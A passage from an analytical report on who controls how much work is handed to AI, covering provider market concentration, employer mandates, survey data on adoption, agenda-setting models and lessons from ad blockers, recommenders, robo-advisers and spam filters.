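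Melnick calls these correlations rather than effects. This caution matters because "what everyone else did" in any given year is almost the same for every country. A global event that led many governments to act over several years, such as a major climate summit, could therefore make them look as though they were responding to one another. The analysis accounts for a steady trend in each country, but that would not remove the effect of a worldwide surge.

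American presidential elections give a sharper test. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on leaving the Paris climate agreement, and Joe Biden campaigned in 2020 on cooperating with other countries on climate. If efforts are substitutes, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Trump won and fewer after Biden won. Melnick estimates that they passed slightly fewer after Trump's victory, though the change could be due to chance. After Biden's victory, the probability that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.6 percent. The 2020 estimate gives most weight to the months nearest the election, but it uses laws from more than four years on either side, a period that includes the pandemic and the recovery from it. Melnick reports that the result holds after adjustments meant to account for such events.

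To explain the pattern, Melnick adds learning to a free-riding model. There are two countries. The first chooses how much effort, a₁, to put into climate policy, and the second observes this before choosing its own effort, a₂. Neither knows how large the economic return from green policy will be, but each has some private information about it. Both benefit from their combined effort, with diminishing returns, and each pays for its own. If the two countries' efforts count equally and the second pays c₂ per unit, its best choice is

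a₂ = E² / (4c₂²) − a₁

where E is the return it expects after seeing what the first country did. (This is the case in which it expects green policy to pay.)

The last term represents free-riding. Suppose c₂ is 0.5, so that a₂ = E² − a₁, where E is the return the second country expects. If it expects a return of 2, it contributes 3 units when the first country contributes 1, but only 2 units when the first contributes 2. However, the second country may take the extra effort as a sign that the first has good information about green policy. If its expected return then rises to 2.5, it contributes 4.25 units, more than the original 3. If its expected return rises only to 2.1, it contributes about 2.4 units, less than the original 3, because free-riding outweighs the effect of the higher expectation.

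In general, Melnick finds that learning has the stronger effect when a country's optimism about green policy outweighs its concern about the risk. Learning and free-riding always both operate, so a positive correlation between countries' policies doesn't show that free-riding has disappeared, because another force may just be stronger. Much of what Kennard and Schnakenberg defend could therefore still hold, even though they model efforts as substitutes.

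The evidence that countries are learning from each other, rather than reacting to the same events, is weaker. In 31 European and Latin American countries, policies were stricter when the public considered climate change more serious. Melnick also uses a survey in which about 900 climate negotiators and scientists rated countries' climate pledges. Countries whose pledges they thought more ambitious later had stricter policies, but an extra point on the five-point rating was associated with only about 0.02 points on a policy scale from 0 to 10. The experts may also just be good at recognising which governments are serious. Individual cases are more suggestive. In 2020, for instance, President Moon Jae-in of South Korea campaigned on a green programme that explicitly used the EU's as a template.

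Distributive conflict and free-riding can also work together. A British Academy paper, *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, describes how the costs of climate action fall mainly on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to stop the policy. When this happens in many countries, states fail to act collectively, largely because of their domestic politics. Gazmararian and Tingley (2026), in *The Political Economy of the Clean Energy Transition*, note that researchers still often treat the two explanations as rivals and mostly study industrialised democracies. They combine the explanations in a framework based on credibility, which is meant to explain when governments can reduce opposition and build coalitions for climate policy.

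Both views could be partly right. Users could face a commons problem, in which no one can protect human influence by delegating less to AI alone, while a few providers lobby against the rules that would solve it. The providers would then be the obstacle to a solution.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

The parties in the climate dispute are mostly states. Even the commons account is about roughly 200 governments, some of them very large, and each can pass laws that bind its own citizens. Small users of AI have no comparable power. The office worker is more like a driver deciding whether to take the bus than a country deciding whether to sign a treaty. Evidence that governments don't wait for one another is therefore of little help in predicting whether small users would.

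The harm from delegation is also harder to identify than the harm from carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so everyone in the climate dispute knows which activity harms others. The harm from delegation, d, probably varies enormously between tasks and may be negative for some, as the negotiation experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggested. Two researchers could therefore agree about who drives delegation and still disagree about whether there is too much of it.

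Concentrated interests may also be arranged differently in AI than in climate policy. Climate policy threatens established companies that have already paid for mines and oil wells. With AI, some established groups have reason to support restrictions. Medical and legal associations, for example, already have members, money and the selective incentives that Olson described, and they may want to protect their members' work from automation. That would make AI policy less one-sided, at least in the professions, than the example of the 1.2 billion users implies.

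Learning could also have the opposite result. In Melnick's model, a country that acts early can persuade others that green policy is worthwhile. Similarly, a company that delegates work to AI early may persuade its competitors that delegation is worthwhile, and they may copy it even if the technology later disappoints them. A company that holds back sends a much less useful signal, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being responsible or has fallen behind.

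### Four tests for AI

The climate researchers often found that both accounts could explain the same evidence. Researchers studying AI delegation are more likely to avoid this if they ask questions whose answers depend on which view is right.

A company or user drives delegation to the extent that their decisions change how much work goes to AI after everyone else has adjusted. If an employer takes AI tools away from its 20,000 staff and 15,000 of them keep delegating with apps on their own phones, only 5,000 people's delegation depended on the employer. Likewise, if a provider withdraws a product and its customers move to a rival within a week, the provider didn't control the total, even if the provider was large. The total should therefore recover after almost any single company's change of mind if small users drive delegation, whereas some of those changes should cause a lasting fall if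 a few actors drive it. The answer will probably vary by task, since a student can find another chatbot, but someone whose insurer uses AI to judge her claim can't choose a human assessor instead.

It also matters whether users would choose differently if they had other options. Opinion surveys can't settle this, because people may delegate more than they say they want to, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. A better test would give similar people different options and compare what they do, for example by leaving the drafting function off for half of an office, or by giving half of the staff two days for the report. If most people delegate either way, their own preferences explain a lot. If delegation drops sharply, whoever set the deadline or the default has considerable power over the total. Political scientists call power over which options people can choose from *agenda control*. The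 researcher or an outside event has to create the differences in options, since a provider may have switched a function on because its users were asking for it.

Another test is whether large actors hold back when others do. Suppose one provider stops selling AI for a certain kind of decision. If its rivals take the customers, the providers face a commons problem of their own, despite being few. If the rivals also stop, a few companies may be able to limit delegation in a way that millions of users could not. Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection applies here, because a few self-interested firms need not reciprocate, and their failure to do so wouldn't show that they lack influence over delegation. As with Melnick's correlations, there may also be a shared cause. Two providers that stop in the same month may both be reacting to the same accident or threatened lawsuit rather than to each other.

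The political part of the view needs different evidence, showing whether policy follows organised interests when most people want something else. Cases where providers and the public agree can't show this, because a government that listens to either will do the same thing. Even a law that providers want and most voters oppose could have another explanation, such as the government's fear of falling behind a rival country. Stronger evidence would be similar governments, facing similar public opinion and similar rivals, passing different laws depending on how hard the industry had lobbied.

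## Who decides what work is handed to AI

Work usually reaches an AI system in three steps: a provider offers a capability, an organisation adopts it and a person hands over a task. Some work skips a step. An employee can paste her notes into a chatbot on her own phone, whether or not her employer has adopted one. If a company's software sends every customer query straight to an AI model, no employee has to hand over each query.

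Any of the three parties can usually stop a particular task from going to AI. Whether the total amount of work delegated to AI would stay lower once everyone else adjusted depends on how easy that party is to replace.

### Concentration among providers

If only one company sold AI models, nobody could replace it. Economists measure how close a market is to that point with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is

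40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in this example has 40 percent of sales but accounts for 53 percent of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, here 3.3. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

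The market for AI models is well above that line. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models and that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took 27 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026). Those two shares alone contribute 2,329 to the index. The other 33 percent adds almost nothing if many small companies split it and 1,089 if one company has it all, so the index is between about 2,330 and 3,420, roughly the same as in a market split equally among three or four firms.

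Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and it counted only spending on *APIs*, the interfaces through which a customer's own software sends work to a model, so its figures leave out chatbot subscriptions. Spending is also an imperfect measure of delegation, because a company can delegate a lot of work cheaply with an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

Consumer use has been even more concentrated. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) puts ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI chatbots at 80 to 90 percent, which gives a concentration index of at least 6,400. That figure is old for such a new market, but in February 2026 Axios still described ChatGPT as the leader among consumers.

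### Whether customers can leave

The index measures the size of the leading firms without showing how secure their positions are. It would stay at 3,000 even if the firms with 40 and 30 percent swapped places every year. A similar change has happened among providers. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share rose from 24 to 40 percent while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent.

Payment records show a similar change over a few months. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that, of the companies whose card and invoice payments Ramp handles, 35.9 percent paid OpenAI in January 2026, 19.5 percent paid Anthropic and 4.5 percent paid Google. By April, Anthropic was ahead with 34.4 percent to OpenAI's 32.3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Ramp's customers are mostly American and tend to adopt technology early, so the levels may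 not hold for other businesses. The percentages also count customers, not spending, so they can't go into the index.

Many companies pay more than one provider. Axios reports that about 79 percent of OpenAI's customers on Ramp also paid Anthropic, but this doesn't fit Ramp's own January figures. OpenAI's customers were 35.9 percent of companies, so 79 percent of them would be about 28 percent of companies, and only 19.5 percent paid Anthropic at all. The figures would fit if 79 percent of *Anthropic's* customers also paid OpenAI. This would also explain how Anthropic could quadruple its share of companies in a year while OpenAI's barely changed. Companies seem to have added a provider more often than they replaced one.

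A company with accounts at two AI providers can move work between them quickly. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp describes the cost of switching between the two providers' coding tools as minimal, and lists platforms that run cheap open models among its fastest-growing vendors. If one provider stopped selling a tool for a common task such as coding, most of its customers could probably buy a similar one elsewhere, and the total amount of work delegated to AI would recover. The only provider offering a new capability has more control, but only until a rival catches up. Nobody could delegate work to AI without providers as a group, but this matters only if they would withhold their tools together.

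Competition among providers may also increase delegation. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) note in *The state of AI in 2026*, a report on the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, that the price of a token, the small piece of text by which providers usually bill, has fallen while the number of tokens companies use has risen even faster. Competition is evidence against the claim that any one provider sets the total amount of delegation, but providers can still raise that total by undercutting one another.

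### Adoption by firm size

Between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) reports from the same survey that 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 32 percent of those with 100 to 249 and fewer than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. Use among firms with fewer than 20 employees hardly changed over those months. By 9 August, rates still ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest, according to survey figures in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*.

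These rates aren't comparable with the Bureau's older ones. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether a firm uses AI in any business function, so more firms can answer yes.

Large firms employ so many people that their decisions cover more of the workforce than a count of firms suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that uses a special set of AI questions in the same survey, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

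This gives some support to the view that large adopters drive delegation, but many thousands of American firms have 250 or more employees, and the national total would hardly change if any one of them gave up AI. A large employer can have a great deal of control over its own staff's work and still matter almost as little to the whole economy as the office worker does to her company.

The Census figures are also a poor measure of how much work each firm delegates. A manufacturer with one marketing assistant who uses a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated its call centre. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, so most are closer to the manufacturer than to the bank.

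McKinsey's survey comes closer to measuring depth because it covered *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. In May and June 2026, 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenue above 1 billion dollars said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the figure was 22 percent in both years. If these answers are accurate, the most far-reaching kind of delegation is spreading mainly through large organisations.

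McKinsey's survey results should be read with caution. The firm sells advice on adopting AI, respondents decide for themselves what "scaling" means, and the smaller organisations include companies with revenue of several hundred million dollars. Senior people also dominate the sample. When asked about their own experience of AI at work, 654 top executives answered, but only 195 people without management duties did. Executives know what they have approved, but they may not know how their staff use it or what staff do without approval.

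About a fifth of respondents said their organisation had constrained its use of AI because of operating costs. An employer that caps its AI budget limits how much work its staff can hand over, even if they would prefer to hand over more.

### A company that asked for twice the output

Some employers expect their staff to use AI. Shopify's chief executive called effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases and studies a third in detail, at an unnamed medium-sized software company.

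In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its developers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. He chose to measure this by the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for checking before they join the main version. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

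To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they first used an AI tool with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Because developers started at different times, this comparison can separate the effect of starting from other changes at the company. In their preferred comparison, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started, and the gain grew with use, reaching roughly 46 percent at the April 2026 level of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave smaller average effects, neither significant at the 5 percent level.

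The change tied to the date of the email was small, at about 10 percent. The order may have mattered more than this suggests, because the analysis measures the change after the email separately from each developer's use of AI. If the email led a developer to start using an AI tool, her gain counts as an effect of starting, not of the email. The analysis therefore can't show whether the order or the developers' own choices mattered more. He and colleagues describe the mandate as the catalyst for adoption and say that most developers took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the wave that followed it. But the company introduced Claude Code at around the same time, so developers might have taken it up without any target.

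The records on delegation are more striking than those on output. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from 42 dollars per developer in July 2025 to 856 dollars in April 2026. The company paid for all of it and set no limit. If it stopped paying, some developers might carry on with a cheap subscription of their own, but few would spend 856 dollars a month to do their employer's work, so delegation on this scale seems to depend on the employer paying for it.

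This company is therefore the clearest case of a large adopter controlling the total amount of work handed to AI, though only within the company itself. It was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with generous budgets and many new software projects, so other companies with similar targets may see much less change.

### Who gave up checking

The same company's code reviews show how handing one task to AI can force a decision about another. Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

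Part of this was the company's decision to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, but part came from the reviewers. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment. As far as the records show, nobody told reviewers to stop commenting, but they had twice as much to read.

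Hila's model of unchecked delegation fits the reviewers' behaviour quite well, but here the extra work came from management's target. The available measures didn't show the fall in quality that Hila predicts. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't unusually likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. Both measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

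Data from other organisations suggest that a few heavy users may account for much of the missing review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public software projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for pull requests with such traces was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the calculation gives more weight to the number of contributors than to the number of pull requests. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before any AI use was detectable in the data, and it later fell below 30 percent. People who already skipped review may have begun to produce more pull requests.

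### What one employer's records show about providers

The company's changes of tools also offer evidence about the providers' influence. Its developers first used a tool called Cursor, moved largely to Claude Code from July 2025, and lost access to Cursor when the company dropped it in February 2026. Delegation grew throughout, and dropping Cursor had no visible effect on the total. Under the test, this is the expected result if providers are replaceable.

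It is harder to say whether providers raise the total by releasing better models. The share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model caused the rise. He and colleagues tested this kind of claim by inventing a release in August 2025, when no new model came out. In their analysis of output, the invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Use was climbing so steeply that any date would have looked like a turning point. Developers may well have handed over more work because models improved, but one company's records can't separate that effect from the effects of growing experience and an employer that kept paying.

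### Workers who start without their employer

The best evidence on what workers do when nobody asks them to use AI comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering eleven occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21 percent allowed it and 6 percent banned it.

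Among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot, or offer training, 41 percent had still used a chatbot at work. Encouragement costs an employer almost nothing, but use was higher with encouragement alone (76 percent) than with training alone (69 percent) or a company chatbot alone (57 percent). With all three, the rate was 93 percent.

Daily use differed more, at 7 percent without any initiative and 28 percent with all three. If the employers' initiatives caused the whole difference in both measures, ending them would stop 52 of the 93 percent from ever using a chatbot at work, a little over half, and 21 of the 28 percent from using one daily, or three quarters. On these numbers, workers try AI largely on their own, while regular use depends much more on the employer.

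Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparison descriptive, and the supposition is probably too strong. An employer may start to encourage chatbots because half the staff already use them, in which case the workers influenced the employer. But the workplaces were fairly similar. Firms' recorded characteristics explained just 1.3 percent of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, and the results held when they accounted for workers' detailed tasks. Firm size made no difference to encouragement, though larger firms were more likely to buy a company chatbot. This qualifies the American pattern, in which large firms lead.

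An earlier experiment by the same two economists, reported in *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), points to another limit on workers' choices. Workers saw considerable potential in the tool but often reported that employer restrictions or a lack of training held them back. Some of them received expert assessments of how much time ChatGPT could save, which changed their beliefs but hardly changed their use. If workers had only been weighing the benefit b against the effort, learning that b was larger should have led more of them to delegate. The small response suggests that employers, or workers' own lack of skill, were the obstacle. Employers have since removed some of these obstacles. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 business and technology leaders, the share of workers with employer-approved AI tools rose from under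 40 to around 60 percent within a year.

### Use that employers don't report

A worker who uses AI without encouragement isn't necessarily breaking a rule, since many employers allow it or have no policy. This makes unsanctioned use hard to count directly, but two American surveys give a rough idea of how much use employers fail to report. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their work in November 2025, up from 33 percent in August 2024. At about the same time, firms that reported any use of AI employed only 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

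Even if every employee of those firms had used AI, another 9 percent of workers must have used it at firms that reported none. That is more than a fifth of all the workers who used it, and the real share would be larger, because many employees of adopting firms don't use AI. This estimate is rough because the two surveys are only loosely comparable. One covers individuals, some of whom may be self-employed or work for the government, and the other covers businesses. A manager who knows that her staff occasionally consult a chatbot may also not count this as the firm using AI.

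Still, it is difficult to explain the whole gap that way, and the gap agrees with the Danish result. An employer that wanted to prevent light use of chatbots would need its staff to cooperate, because they can reach the same systems on their own phones. The commons view is strongest for this kind of use. Workers can easily get occasional help with an email without their employer, but it is much harder to replace the employer as the buyer of agents that write most of a company's code.

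### Work that nobody hands over case by case

Anthropic's figures on how customers use Claude distinguish two broad kinds of use. In *automation*, a person gives an instruction and leaves Claude to complete the task, or only passes back corrections. In *augmentation*, the person works on the task with Claude, has it check their work or uses it to learn. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* classed 77 percent of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of the conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot. By November, automation on Claude.ai had fallen to 45 percent (Anthropic, 2026).

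The difference between the channels makes sense because a chatbot user is present to answer the model's questions, while a company that uses the API writes a program to send work to the model, often so that no one needs to be present. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes two such uses whose share of API traffic had at least doubled in three months: sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and monitoring financial markets and proposing trades. An organisation decides once to delegate this work, and its program then sends the model thousands of tasks. No small user takes part in that decision, and the person who receives the sales email may not know about it. If the organisation reversed its decision, its staff would be unlikely to recreate the program themselves.

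The API figures don't separate large adopters from small ones, however, because anyone can write software that uses the API, and a growing share of its traffic comes from Claude Code. The March report also says that automation through the API "decreased sharply" by February 2026. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. That may be right, since Claude Code breaks a coding job into many smaller requests, each with its own label, but the report doesn't confirm or rule it out. These figures therefore don't support a forecast that businesses will automate more and more of their use.

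### How much autonomy users grant

People who hand over a task can still differ in how much of it they leave to the system. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translation scores low because the original text largely determines the result, while building a website scores high because Claude has to choose among many designs.

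Autonomy was on average 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of the difference arose because people used Claude Code for different things, and the rest because they left more to Claude when making the same kind of thing. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post or article took 13 or more rounds of discussion, whereas the user gave a single instruction in the typical Claude Code session that produced one.

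Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining this difference. Claude Code users more often choose the most powerful model, but even among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code sessions had 0.26 points more autonomy. If Anthropic is right, a provider's product design, including its defaults, can affect how far customers delegate, even when each customer is free to give detailed instructions.

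The comparison can't establish that the product influences how much work people delegate, because users choose the product. Someone who wants to discuss every paragraph of an article opens the chatbot, and someone who wants a finished draft may open Claude Code, so the difference in delegation might exist even if the products had no influence. Randomly assigning people to one product or the other, with the same article to write, would separate the two explanations.

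Experience doesn't appear to make people hand over more work, at least in the chatbot. The March report found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier worked on tasks together with Claude more often than newer users did, and were less likely to give an instruction without following up. Hila's model, in which users gradually come to accept whatever they get, would suggest the opposite. But the report compares different people at one point in time. The early users may always have been more careful, and those who grew careless or bored and left are no longer in the data.

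Users who delegate a lot also seem content to do so. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 survey respondents to records of their Claude use, and those whose sessions were more automated were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most participants were reluctant to let AI negotiate for them again. But Anthropic surveyed people who had already chosen Claude and used it regularly, and about 30 percent of them worked in computing and mathematical jobs.

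In all of these figures, a provider is measuring its own customers with its own classification system. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the results look, and outsiders can't check the conversations. Anthropic also can't tell whether people who stop handing work to Claude have gone back to doing it themselves or moved to a competitor, so its records can't show whether total delegation to AI has fallen.

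## Who sets the options that users choose from

Records of what people delegate to AI rarely show what other options they had. For example, an office worker might have to choose between using her software's drafting function and missing a deadline. If she would have preferred more time to write the report, or software without the function, but was offered neither, her choice is poor evidence of what she wanted.

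Scholars of power in American towns once faced a similar problem. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) observed that sociologists kept finding a small elite in charge, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. They thought many researchers had looked only at open decisions. People can also use power to keep an awkward question from coming up at all, which Bachrach and Baratz called "nondecision-making". A town council may vote freely on every item on its agenda and still never discuss pollution, because a factory owner has made sure nobody raises it.

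Agenda control is the power to decide which options people get to consider. It is hard to study because a question that never came up leaves no vote to count, but a simple model can show how much someone could gain from controlling the agenda.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

The main example in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) is a school budget that officials propose and residents vote for or against. If the residents reject it, the schools get a fallback amount set by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The officials want the largest possible budget, know what the voters want, and make only one proposal. Voters who would prefer a modest budget will still approve a large one if the alternative is no money for schools.

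The same reasoning applies to a provider that wants people to delegate as much as possible. Suppose delegation runs from 0, where a person does all her work herself, to 10, where AI does all of it. A user would most like 4, and dislikes too much delegation as strongly as too little, so her satisfaction with a level x is

u(x) = −|x − 4|

Her software has no AI at present, and the provider offers her a single new version. If she refuses, she stays at 0, four steps below what she wants. She will therefore accept anything up to four steps above it, and the provider can get 8, twice the amount she wanted. (At exactly 8 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she accepts.)

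A better fallback reduces what the provider can get. If she falls back on a level q below 4, the highest offer she will accept is

4 + (4 − q) = 8 − q

With a basic tool at level 2, she would refuse anything above 6, and with one at level 3, anything above 5. If she disliked each step above her preferred level of delegation twice as much as each step below it, the provider could get her to accept at most 6, even with a fallback of 0.

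A fallback above 4 has a different effect. If an automatic update has already moved her to 6, she will refuse 7, but she stays at 6 because the provider has no reason to offer her 4. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the fallback and the officials cannot change it, but a software company often can. If it withdraws an old version that suited her at 4, she must choose between the new version and nothing, and she will again accept up to 8.

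A rival offer works like a better fallback. If another company sells a tool at 5, the first provider can't get more than 5 from her. Two providers competing for her would undercut each other until one offered 4. But she gains nothing from having two providers if both sell only 8, so the rivals have to offer different things.

Most providers sell one product to many people. Suppose three users would like delegation levels of 2, 4 and 5. They have no AI now, so they would accept up to 4, 8 and 10. If each decides for herself, the provider does best by offering 8, which the last two users accept, for a total of 16. If it offered 4, all three would accept, for a total of 12. If it offered 10, only the last user would accept, for a total of 10. If the three work in an office that decides by majority vote, the offer of 8 passes and the first user must accept it too, which raises the total to 24.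 A provider can therefore gain more by setting the options for a large adopter than for the same people individually.

School budget votes in Oregon let researchers test the role of the fallback. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected a budget often fell back on very little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

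The starting point may matter less if the same person can keep making proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who puts a series of proposals to voters, choosing each one based on the result of the last vote. Under a condition that holds for many kinds of policy, she always gets her favourite outcome, even though the voters can see what she is doing. A single user on the scale from 0 to 10 is safe from this, because once she has 4 she will refuse every increase. An organisation may be less safe if its departments want different things, since a different majority might support each step.

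Rosenthal himself wrote that the setter model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The model simplifies software even more, because a user can often switch a feature off or ignore it. It is mainly useful for drawing attention to what happens when a user refuses an option and whether anyone else can offer her another.

### AI that comes with the software

Some Microsoft 365 customers may not have known that they could keep their subscription without AI. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its consumer subscriptions and raised the price. In Australia, a year of the Personal plan went from 109 to 159 Australian dollars. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025. It alleged that the company had told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could pay the higher price or cancel, without mentioning a "Classic" plan that offered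 the subscription without Copilot at the old price. According to the regulator, subscribers discovered this plan only if they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds.

A subscriber might value the office software at 200 dollars a year and Copilot at 10. The new plan leaves her 51 dollars better off than cancelling, so she accepts it if those are the only options she knows about. The Classic plan would leave her 91 dollars better off. On the new plan, she pays for an AI assistant that she values at a fifth of its price, and she appears in the sales figures as a willing customer. But she may never open Copilot, so the figures don't show that she delegates anything.

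On phones, companies compete for the places where people first come across an AI system. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred it from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini AI app. He still allowed Google to pay phone makers and browser companies for placement. In terms of the setter model, the ruling protects rival offers but lets Google keep paying to be the default.

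In a related dispute, Italy's competition authority opened a case in July 2025 because Meta had built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp without users asking for it. Meta then changed its terms to keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp from January 2026. Users could still ignore Meta AI, but the new terms would prevent them from choosing a rival chatbot in the app. In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case.

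These disputes are good evidence that companies try to control the options and think defaults are worth a lot of money. None of them measures how much more work people hand over to AI as a result, and a default may affect only which company's AI people use.

### Four earlier technologies

In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) look for longer-term effects in four older technologies that were also promoted as acting for their users. They ask who could influence what these tools did, and whether that influence lasted.

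Ad blockers began as tools that users largely controlled. Volunteers maintained shared lists of advertising addresses, the best known being EasyList, and anyone who disagreed with an entry could argue for a change or edit their own copy. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" adverts through and charged large advertisers for this. In 2017 an industry coalition that included Google published standards for adverts, and from 2019 Google's Chrome browser enforced them for all its users. Google, the largest seller of this advertising, thus gained much of the control over what counted as acceptable.

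Google also announced new rules for Chrome extensions in 2019, called Manifest V3. Ad blockers could previously inspect each request a web page made and decide whether to block it. The new rules require them to give Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many they can use. Google didn't ban ad blockers, and it defended the change as a way to improve speed and stop malicious extensions from spying on users. Developers disagree about how much blocking power was lost. Firefox kept the old method, and uBlock Origin, an ad blocker that rejects paid exceptions, still works fully there.

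Users have never controlled the recommender systems that choose which videos or posts a platform shows. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched from ranking videos mainly by clicks to favouring those that people watched for longer. This made misleading thumbnails less profitable, but it also gave YouTube more time to show adverts. Some browser extensions can rearrange a feed, but only after the platform has decided what goes into it. EU law now requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling users, but early audits found that they had done so only to a limited extent.

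*Robo-advisers* are automated services that ask clients about their finances and attitude to risk, then invest their money. They made diversified portfolios available to people who could not afford a human adviser. But audits between about 2018 and 2020 found that some questions had no visible effect on the advice, and that two services could give quite different portfolios to clients with the same risk label.

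The robo-advisers also provide the most direct evidence about defaults. Investors who had previously held only shares kept one platform's default of 50 percent in shares, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. This was a large shift in an important decision, and the clients could have reversed it themselves. The title of the study that found this, Bräuer's *Nudged into Better Portfolios and Lower Risk*, suggests that the default benefited many of them. A default can therefore strongly influence choices without harming anyone, and clients may have kept this one because they trusted the advice they had signed up for.

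Spam filtering started with volunteers too. From the late 1990s, groups such as Spamhaus published lists of addresses that sent junk mail. Any mail operator could use the lists, and senders who thought they had been listed by mistake could dispute it in public. The lists had faults, such as blocking whole regions because of a few offenders. Then criminals began sending spam from huge networks of hijacked computers, and large email providers responded with filters trained on data that only they had. These filters worked much better, and people now see far less spam. But a small organisation whose newsletters disappear into spam folders may never learn why. The industry forum that coordinates the standards restricts its membership and meets in private.

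### Better results with less influence

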